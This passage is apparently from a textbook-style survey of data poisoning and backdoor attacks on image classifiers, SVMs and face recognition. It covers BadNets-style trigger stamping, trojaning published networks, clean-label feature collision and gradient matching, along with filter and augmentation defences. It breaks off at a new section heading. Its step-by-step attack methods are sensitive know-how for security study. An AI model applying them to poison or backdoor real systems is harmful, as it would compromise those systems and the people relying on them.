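An attacker who can place a point anywhere can sometimes change a linear model without limit, as the knife photo with c = 10 suggests. An obvious defence is to delete outliers before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied how much damage any attack could do despite two such filters.

Both filters use the centre of each class, which is the average of its examples. The sphere filter deletes an example if it is too far from its own class's centre in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres. Suppose the centres of "knife" and "other" are 4 units apart, the sphere filter allows 3.5 units and the slab filter allows 2. A photo labelled "other" that lies 3 units from the "other" centre, directly towards the "knife" centre, passes the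 sphere filter but not the slab filter. If it lies 3 units away at right angles to the line, it passes both. The slab filter catches many of the mislabelled examples that would pull the boundary most directly.

To bound the damage, Steinhardt and colleagues used the fact that the learner could always settle for any given model θ. Each poisoned point that passes the filters can then cost no more than the worst acceptable point. If there are n clean examples and εn poisoned ones, the total loss divided by n is at most

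U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point the filters accept)

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so that loss can't exceed U(θ) for any θ, whatever the attacker adds. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data alone can't exceed U(θ) either. For example, if θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, the worst acceptable point has a loss of 0.2 and ε is 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained model misclassifies at most 11% of the clean data.

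The bound on test error is approximate. It assumes enough data for the training and test losses to be close, filters that do not delete important clean examples, and a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. It limits the average error but does not guarantee any individual prediction. Calculating it requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters on datasets known to be clean, but not to certify a model trained on data that may already contain poison.

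An algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest bound. It repeatedly finds the acceptable point with the highest loss and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The points it finds also form an attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, no other attack can do much more.

The researchers first tested an idealized filter that knew the true centres. Even with 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones (30% by their measure, but 23% of the combined data), no attack they tried raised an SVM's error above 4% on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 or on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photos. The guaranteed limits on the error were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. When the SVM classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, just 3 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to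 the classification, and the two centres are close together, so the attacker has many places to put poison that the filter will accept.

A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include the poison. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference on the image datasets, and the researchers could still guarantee a low loss. With 30%, their attack raised the error from about 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on Dogfish. The attack put almost all the poison in one place, which shifted the estimated centre of a class. This rotated the line between the centres, so the slab filter accepted points far on the wrong side.

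### Why clustered poison looks normal

An attacker may not need to shift the centres. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) limited the attacker to 3% poison and tested five filters, each of which deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three compare each example with the rest of the training set, and a small cluster of poisoned examples can distort that comparison.

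- The nearest-neighbour filter deletes examples that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour. A lone poisoned email in an empty region is easy to spot, but in a group of six near-copies, each has five close neighbours.
- The loss filter trains a provisional model on all the data and deletes the examples that fit it worst. The model can afford to ignore one strange email. If there are 60 almost identical ones, fitting one fits them all, so the model adjusts to them and their loss falls.
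- The singular value decomposition (SVD) filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and deletes examples that lie far outside them. A large enough cluster can make its own direction one of the main ones.

Outlier detectors of this kind are suited to errors that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned points so that each makes the others look ordinary.

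An attacker loses little by clustering the poison. Koh and colleagues proved that, for an SVM with two classes and a fixed filter of a common geometric type, copies of two distinct points, one in each class, can produce any model that a more scattered attack could, using no more poison. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool this way, because 3% poison barely moves the average of a class. The attacks therefore search for the most damaging points within these filters' limits. One of the three attacks uses an improved version of the 2012 gradient search.

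In a faster attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model for the learner to produce. The attacker trains candidates on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels, to find one with a high test error that still fits the clean data fairly well. At this "decoy" model, the gradient from the clean examples would move the weights away. The attacker then looks for acceptable poisoned points whose gradients cancel that one, so that training settles near the decoy. On an ordinary processor, this attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on a spam dataset, compared with 286 minutes for the gradient search. The third attack also uses decoys and did slightly more damage.

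The table gives the highest errors that Koh and colleagues reported with 3% poison, each with whichever of the five filters worked best.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

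On the Enron data, about 124 poisoned emails made the spam filter wrong eight times as often. The older attacks the researchers tried could not get past the defensive filters. Label flipping, for example, was far weaker, which suggests an attacker facing such filters needs to control the inputs as well as the labels. The small effect on the digits dataset matches the earlier guarantee for it. Koh and colleagues suspected the text datasets were more vulnerable because they have more features and less clearly separated classes, but left the question open.

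These attackers had large advantages, since they knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and they chose the labels. They also had to fool only automatic filters. A person might have spotted the poisoned emails, because each was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any readable message. When the defender used a different loss function or a quicker training method than the attacker expected, the loss filter removed much of the damage, though the other four filters still failed.

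In tests with the sphere filter, stronger regularization, the penalty on large weights, generally made the damage worse, even though it limits the influence of any one example. A model restricted to small weights had more trouble fitting the poison and the clean data together, and it made more errors on clean data.

The hinge loss is part of the weakness. If a learner could directly minimize its number of mistakes, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to its error on the clean training examples, or about 3.1 percentage points for 3% poison. On the Enron data, the test error rose by 21 points. Unlike a count of mistakes, the hinge loss on a single point has no upper limit, so a badly misclassified poisoned point can outweigh many ordinary examples, and the SVM moves its boundary to reduce that point's loss. Minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard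 in general, and a loss with an upper limit would bring back the local optima that convex training avoids.

Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem, since even a perfect model of normal data can admit points that shift the data's averages. A small trusted dataset would help, as it does for RONI, but it may be expensive to collect and would itself become a target. They were more hopeful about learning methods that provably resist poisoning. These included a practical method that Steinhardt had helped develop that year, though they had not yet tried to break it.

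## BadNets: hidden triggers in neural networks

Around 2017, researchers turned from making networks generally inaccurate, which a customer's tests would probably reveal, to planting backdoors. By then, training a large image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors, so many developers paid a cloud company to do it or fine-tuned a network that someone else had published. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that two days before a major conference deadline that year, Amazon's price for a machine with 16 graphics processors reached its ceiling of $144 an hour. Outsourcing gives a dishonest supplier much more control than the attackers of SVMs had.

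### What the customer can check

In outsourced training, the customer sends the supplier a training set and a design that fixes the number, size and type of the network's layers. The supplier returns the weights. The customer then tests the network on validation images the supplier has never seen, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target a\*. A dishonest supplier can add training images, change labels, alter the training settings or even write the weights by hand, but can't change the design, because the customer would notice extra layers.

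The returned weights Θ must meet two conditions:

- The accuracy of Θ on the customer's validation set is at least a\*.
- For every input x that contains the trigger, Θ outputs l(x), a label that the attacker chose and that an honestly trained network would not give.

The label l(x) can be the same for all inputs or depend on x. In a looser version, any wrong answer to a triggered input counts as success.

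The other case is transfer learning, in which the customer downloads a trained network and adapts it to a related task. The attacker doesn't see the new training data and can't pick a target label, because the new labels don't exist yet. The attacker therefore aims for a network that, after the customer retrains it, is accurate on clean inputs and wrong on inputs containing the trigger.

### How stamped copies teach the rule

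Gu and colleagues began with the MNIST digits and a standard convolutional network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. The attack has four steps:

1. Copy a random share of the training images.
2. Stamp the trigger on each copy, here by brightening the corner pixel.
3. Give each copy the attacker's label, so that a stamped 7 becomes an "8".
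4. Add the copies to the untouched originals and train on everything.

As with the sticker in the knife filter, the network stays accurate on ordinary images because it trains on the clean originals, and it learns from the stamped copies to give images with the trigger the attacker's label. An original 7 and its stamped copy differ in one pixel but have different labels, so a network that ignores the pixel must get one of them wrong.

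An attacker who could change the network's design could add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to switch to the attacker's answer. The existing layers can do the same job with suitable weights. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose d is 1 if the earlier layers have detected the shape of a 7, and s is 1 if the corner pixel is bright. A neuron that computes max(0, d + s − 1) outputs 1 for a stamped 7 and 0 for a clean 7 or any other digit. If the shape adds 1 to the score for "7" and this neuron adds 2 to the score for "8", the network classifies a stamped 7 as an 8 and a clean 7 correctly. Training need not produce this exact arrangement, but ten such neurons could change every digit, a small fraction of the 512 in the network's last hidden layer.

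The researchers found that some filters in the network's first convolutional layer responded specifically to the trigger. Filters are small grids of weights that the layer slides across the image.

BadNets first trained networks to misclassify one digit as another when the image was stamped with the trigger, and tried all 90 pairs. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and each network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of stamped images. BadNets then trained a network to classify every stamped digit as the next one. This worked on 99.4% of stamped images, and the network's clean error was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor. A poisoning rate of 10% was enough for the attack to work. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but raised the clean error. This is an easy case for the attacker because no clean image has a bright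 pixel in the corner where the trigger is stamped.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The next experiment used a detector that finds road signs in photos taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Gu and colleagues trained it on a US dataset of 8,612 images, some with a picture about the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the sign. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

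| Trigger in training | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the yellow square, overall clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, with the loss reaching 12 points for the bomb. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but would have needed to know how well a detector without a backdoor recognizes speed-limit signs.

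The sticker alone accounts for only a small part of the success rate. In a related test, a detector without a backdoor recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it misread at most 18.7%.

The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how reliably it works in different light or from different angles.

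### What survives retraining

To test transfer learning, Gu and colleagues adapted the US detector to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract shapes and colours, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Networks are often reused this way because their early layers are useful for many tasks.

The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the yellow square. A network derived from a US detector without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively. The backdoor therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 points on signs with the square and did not lower it on clean signs.

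The US detector had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present. Retraining on Swedish signs left that layer unchanged, and the same neurons responded to stickers on those signs. The clean Swedish images hardly activated them, so the new layers had little chance to learn to ignore them. This probably explains why the trigger caused scattered errors instead of a single label chosen by the attacker.

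An attacker can amplify those signals before publishing the network. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20, accuracy on stickered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%. The honest network scored 70.2%, and the difference is the paper's headline figure, an average drop of 25%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. Multiplying the weights by 100 cut accuracy on stickered signs to 30.8%, but it also cut clean accuracy to 59.4%, which would make a customer more likely to reject the network.

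Substituting a backdoored network for a clean one looked easy. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of trained networks, was a wiki page with links to 39 models. An attacker could edit a link or break into the server hosting the file. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can reveal a substitution, but 22 entries didn't include one. Another model's hash didn't match its file, probably because of an innocent update, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which would show who supplied a network but not whether the supplier had trained it honestly.

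### An attacker who only adds photos

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker. This attacker can add a few labelled photos to the training set, perhaps as an insider on the data collection team, but knows neither the network's design nor the other photos. The attacker wants a face recognition system to mistake them for someone else, such as an employee with access to a building.

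They trained a network on a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. When trained without poisoned data, it had an accuracy of 97.8% on clean images. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the input as the target with more than 85% confidence.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of one photo | 5 | 100% |
| Glasses pasted on any face | 57 | About 90% |
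| Noise pattern blended into any photo | 115 | 97% |

The five-image attack is the narrowest. The attacker takes one face photo, adds slight random noise to make five versions, and labels them all with the target's name. The network then misidentifies new noisy versions of the same photo. A pattern that works on any face requires more examples, because the network must learn to ignore the face.

To hide a pattern k in a photo x, the attacker blends them as α·k + (1 − α)·x. With α = 0.2, each pixel is one-fifth pattern, and people hardly notice random noise at that strength. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training photos and a stronger one when attacking the trained model. The test with 115 images used α = 0.2 for training and 0.5 for the attack. The same trick worked with 57 photos of faint purple sunglasses, but with 57 photos of large black-framed glasses it succeeded only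 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggested that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

These poisoning rates are far below the 10% in the digit experiment. Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but they are a larger share of the examples that matter, which are those labeled with the target's name. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so 57 more would make up roughly a tenth of the target's total.

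Real glasses gave mixed results as triggers. Five people each posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses, and the researchers tested each person on a network whose training set included only the other four. With 40 poisoned photos, half of them real and half edited, the sunglasses worked every time for two people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 photos. The reading glasses were even less reliable, though with 80 photos they worked for each person from at least one of the five camera angles.

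Chen and colleagues also tried a simple outlier filter that deleted the 5% of images farthest from the training set's average, but it removed none of the poisoned images in the two attacks they tested. Later detection methods analyze the network's internal activity instead of the raw pixels.

### An attacker with no training data

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), describes an attacker who has a trained network but none of its training data. The attacker downloads a published network, alters it and publishes the altered version.

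The attacker picks a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and a neuron in a middle layer with strong connections to the layer before it. Gradient steps then adjust the colours inside the shape to make the neuron's output as high as possible. In one example, the output rose from 0 to 107. The trigger is optimised this way because an arbitrary logo would affect many neurons slightly, and amplifying all those small effects would disturb the network's normal behaviour.

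The attacker next makes a substitute for the missing training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts with an average of many public face photos and adjusts the pixels until the network outputs that person's name with high confidence. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person, but retraining on it helps the network keep its ability to recognise them.

Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on two versions of each artificial face, a plain one with its own label and a stamped one with the target's label, so half of the retraining set is poison. This rate isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 0.01%, because here the attacker creates the whole retraining set.

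Liu and colleagues attacked five networks. Four were classifiers for faces, speech, age and sentence sentiment. They lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs, and the triggers worked on 89% to 100% of inputs. The fifth network steered a simulated car, which ran off the road when a billboard with the trigger came into view. On a laptop, the attack took about three and a half days for the face network and two to seven hours for each of the others.

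This backdoor also survived retraining. The researchers retrained the last two layers of the age classifier to recognise gender. The retrained network scored 76.2% on clean photos but only 56.0% on photos with the trigger, not much better than guessing between two classes. An untampered network scored 74.8% on the same triggered photos.

Retraining more of the network seems to weaken a backdoor without necessarily removing it. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) reports a different attack whose success rate fell from 38% to 18% when the customer retrained the convolutional layers as well.

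### Why not use an adversarial example?

A stamped trigger requires the attacker to tamper with both the training and the later input, whereas an adversarial example requires tampering only with the input. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) therefore calls such backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes the same comparison with adversarial patches, which are computed patterns that cause errors when added to an image.

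The objection is strongest when the attacker can edit digital images and has a copy of the network to compute the edits on. Chen and colleagues' attacker has no copy and doesn't know the network's design. Gu, Liu and colleagues pointed out in the 2019 version of *BadNets* that a backdoor also lets the attacker choose what the trigger looks like. An adversarial sticker needs a pattern computed to fool the network, while a backdoor can use a plain yellow note. Similarly, printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition must be made specially for each wearer, but if a backdoor's trigger is a pair sold in a shop, anyone can use it.

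Chen and colleagues' small test left open whether ordinary objects work reliably as triggers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They poisoned three face recognition networks, using one object at a time as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 25%, attacks with six of the objects succeeded at least 94% of the time, except that white tape reached 81% on one network. Accuracy on clean photos was 90% or higher, compared with 99–100% without poisoning.

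Earrings worked much less well, with success rates of 58% to 85%, and cut one network's clean accuracy to 63%. The networks relied more on features near the centre of the face than on those at its edges. Wenger and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could get photos of the people in the dataset wearing the object. Such photos may be hard to get, but they found that a real object could also activate a backdoor trained on digitally pasted copies of it.

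A stronger reply to the objection is that some triggers require no change to the input. A semantic backdoor responds to a feature that already occurs in the world, such as a car's purple paint or racing stripe. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who planted such backdoors in federated models, give the example of an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. A backdoor would cause this mistake in every car that uses the model without further action by the attacker, whereas adversarial examples would require visible changes to hundreds of billboards. Most research has concentrated on patterns that the attacker adds, and *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) still describes work on semantic backdoors as scarcer.

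A natural trigger can also turn up in the customer's validation set, so the attacker has to choose a rare one. A few purple cars would barely lower the measured accuracy, but a tester who looked through the errors might notice that several involved purple cars.

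## Poisoning with correctly labelled images

Gu, Chen and their colleagues planted backdoors using stamped images with false labels, such as a 7 marked "8", which a person checking the data can spot. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the person does not have to check every image. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 images with stamps and false labels, and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss under that classifier were poisoned, and several had obviously wrong labels.

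A clean-label attacker avoids this check, and need only post a picture where a data collector will find it.

### Feature collision

Suppose a seller wants the marketplace's filter to pass one particular knife photo, the target t, and can't edit that photo later. The seller takes an ordinary photo of a cushion, the base b, and alters it slightly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, calculated the alteration by solving

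p = the x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers, called features, that the network's second-to-last layer computes for image x. The first term is small when the poison p has nearly the same features as the knife, the second is small when p has nearly the same pixels as the cushion, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts at b and alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the knife's and a correction that pulls the pixels partway back to the cushion's. The attack works, as adversarial examples do, because small changes in pixels can cause large changes in features.

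The poison looks like a cushion to staff, so they label it "other". The network's last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in feature space, and the poison lies on the knife side, right beside the target. Retraining fits the poison's label by rotating the boundary until the poison is on the "other" side, and the target usually ends up there too. The target is not in the training set, so there is no correct label to keep it on the knife side.

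The attack works best in transfer learning, when the victim retrains only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues used a published network to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They attacked 1,099 test images in turn, using one poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attacker knew the network's weights but not the training data. The researchers pointed out that this setup favoured the attack because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every label, including the poison's.

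A single poison failed when the victim retrained all the layers. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, the poison was a frog and the target an airplane. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among the frogs, while the target's stayed among the airplanes. Shafahi and colleagues responded by using many different base images and blending a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. A network cannot easily learn features that separate the target from dozens of varied images that all contain traces of it. With 50 poisons, they got the network to classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were airplanes, the attack succeeded on 53% of those chosen at random and 70% of those the network classified with the least confidence.

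These networks started from trained weights, so the experiment does not show that the attack works on a network trained from scratch. A new network learns different features, and a collision calculated in one network may not occur in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes a "convex polytope" attack designed to transfer to unknown networks. It surrounds the target with several poisons, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A flat boundary that puts all the poisons on one side must then put the target there too.

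### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. It approximates the two-level problem of poisoning by following a few training steps at a time, across many networks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes. Their own method took less than four hours.

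The simplest way to make a network misclassify t would be to add t to the training set with the attacker's label. Each training step would then follow the gradient of the loss on that false example, g_t. A clean-label attacker can't add it, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, g_p, points in nearly the same direction. Geiping and colleagues minimized

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

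The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a network has two weights, with g_t = (0.3, 0.4) and g_p = (0.4, 0.3). The cosine is 0.24/0.25, or 0.96. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 would lower the false example's loss by about 0.025 using its own gradient and by about 0.024 using the poisons' gradient, even though the false example is not in the training data.

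The attacker needs one trained network and keeps its weights fixed. The poisons start as images from the class to which the attacker wants the target assigned. The attacker adds a small random change to each image, then adjusts the changes over 250 steps to reduce B, keeping the change to each pixel value within a set limit. After eight such runs, the attacker keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B.

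The calculation matches the gradients only at that network's weights, and the victim's network takes on many other weights during training, so the match isn't guaranteed to last. But when Geiping and colleagues measured it, the average cosine similarity between the gradients stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas training on clean data pushed the target away from the false label.

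On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and pixel changes limited to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. In the same framework, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and *MetaPoison* 42.5%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the data poisoned and a limit of 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

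That budget let the attacker alter about half the images in one class, because all the poisons come from the same class and an average ImageNet class is 0.1% of the dataset. The attack was weaker against a system whose design the attacker didn't know. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models for customers, with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a limit of 32. For the one target they tried, the false label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but came first in only one.

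### Clean-label backdoors

The attacks above change the model's prediction for one chosen image. A backdoor has to work on any image with the trigger, and a model hardly learns it from correctly labelled images that have only had the trigger stamped on them. Tsipras and colleagues tried this on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Even with a quarter of a class's training images stamped, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class.

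For example, the two-weight knife filter gives each photo a score of w·x + v·s, where s is 1 if the photo contains a sticker. A cushion with x = 0 and a sticker already gets the correct score of 0, so the loss is zero and training doesn't change the sticker's weight v. If the attacker first alters the cushion so that the filter measures x = 0.4, the score is too high by about 0.4. Training then lowers v, and the sticker starts to count as evidence for "other".

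Tsipras and colleagues tried two ways of making images harder to classify before stamping the trigger on them. One used an image generator to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations and worked better. With 75 images perturbed this way, or 1.5% of one class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half the classes, and every poisoned image they inspected still matched its label. The trained network classified the poisoned images correctly with the trigger, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so it was relying on the trigger. Making the images too noisy weakened the attack, probably because the network then learned to use the trigger only when an image had no other clear features.

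Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, left the images easy to classify and added the trigger to many more of them. On handwritten digits, the trigger was a barely visible brightening from left to right. They wanted the network to assign any image with the trigger to the target class, but still recognise clean images of that class. With 40% of the target digit's images altered, the attack succeeded 69% to 91% of the time for the four digits reported, and clean accuracy stayed above 97%. Strengthening the trigger at test time raised the success rate to 86–99%. With only 20% altered and the original trigger, the success rate fell below 30% for two of the four digits. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, but has to control a large part of one class's training images.

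### The fragility benchmark

Each of these attacks worked under conditions its inventors chose. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced four of them with randomly chosen targets and then changed one condition at a time. In their table, the "hidden trigger" attack uses feature collision to give ordinary-looking images the features of images stamped with the trigger, so it never appears in the training set. The clean-label backdoor is an earlier version of Tsipras and colleagues' attack.

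| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training method, with random flips and crops | 51% | 12% or 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network first trained on separate data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
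| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The paper gives two figures for the convex polytope attack under standard training. That attack's original victim was already a ResNet-18.)

The results for mirrored targets matter most for attacks on physical objects, because an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a certain car can't know exactly which picture the camera will take. Mirroring the target image was enough to defeat most feature-collision attacks. Some poisons also no longer looked like their labels, because feature collision had no firm limit on pixel changes. It made one image of a cat unrecognizable.

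The researchers also found that the effect of a given poisoning rate depends on the size of the dataset. They kept the rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

They then ran six attacks through a common test with a pixel limit of 8. Against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and the other five attacks less than 3%. Geiping and colleagues reported 41% for gradient matching on the same test when they calculated the poisons on six networks of three designs. On TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time and a later variant of the polytope attack 44%. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many attacks posed no practical threat but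 that some recent ones were a cause for concern.

Attackers could fix part of this fragility by changing their designs. The clean-label backdoor whose success rate fell to 1% had its trigger in one corner, where a crop can remove it or a flip can move it. Tsipras and colleagues had found the same weakness and repeated the trigger in all four corners. Flips and crops then made the attack stronger. Geiping and colleagues applied random flips and crops while calculating their poisons. When they skipped this step, the victim's own flips and crops cut success from 100% to 32.5%. Adding the step raised success to 91%.

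Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average does not show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 airplane photos, trying to move each into all nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials in 59% of cases, and less than 40% of the time in 17%. Photos that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. For airplanes, the success rate was 47% on the hardest 50 and 94% on the easiest 50. The gap is partly due to targets that needed no attack, since a clean network already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 cases across all ten classes. This way of predicting hard targets did not work consistently on TinyImageNet.

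Clean-label backdoors have since become much more efficient. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger given by a fixed formula, which requires neither training data nor a practice network. The attack had a 96% success rate with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and pixel changes of at most 10, and it also worked against the leading backdoor defences they tried. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its success rate exceeded 83% with 0.4% of the data poisoned, or about 40% of a class of average size. However, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that existing attacks lost much of their effect on artificially generated training images, and *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than mislabelled ones.

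### Augmentation and noisy training as defences

Flips and crops are simple forms of data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of images. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested stronger forms against gradient matching:

- Mixup averages two images and their labels, which discourages the network from carving out a small region around one target.
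- Cutout blanks a random patch.
- CutMix fills the patch from another image and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
- MaxUp makes several altered copies and trains on the one with the highest loss.

They compared these with differentially private training, which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so no single example can change the weights much. The poisoning rate was 1%. The results are averages over 20 runs, so small differences mean little.

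| Defence | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Private training, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Private training, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The claim in the title that there is no accuracy trade-off holds only for the milder augmentations, which fail to stop most adaptive attacks. MaxUp protected best against an adaptive attacker but lowered accuracy by six points. Private training with more noise lowered accuracy by over ten points and stopped fewer adaptive attacks. Geiping and colleagues had found an even larger loss when they used private training to get the success rate below 15%, with accuracy falling by more than 20 points.

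Private training may work better against attacks with fewer poisons. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that it reduced the success of targeted attacks that use one poison and made those with several poisons harder to carry out. Poisoned examples tended to have unusually large gradients, and private training caps the size of gradients. The loss of accuracy remains a drawback, according to *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025).

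CutMix did better than mixup against a visible patch, probably because it often cuts the patch apart, while mixup leaves it whole but fainter. Borgnia and colleagues stamped a small square on correctly labelled images of one CIFAR-10 class. When they stamped the whole class, CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. Most of the accuracy gain came from undoing damage caused by the attack, because a network that sees the patch on every image of a class relies on it and fails to recognize the class without it. When they stamped only 10% of the class, CutMix reduced the success rate from 57% to 23% and raised clean accuracy by one point, to 95%.

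## Finding and removing backdoors in image classifiers

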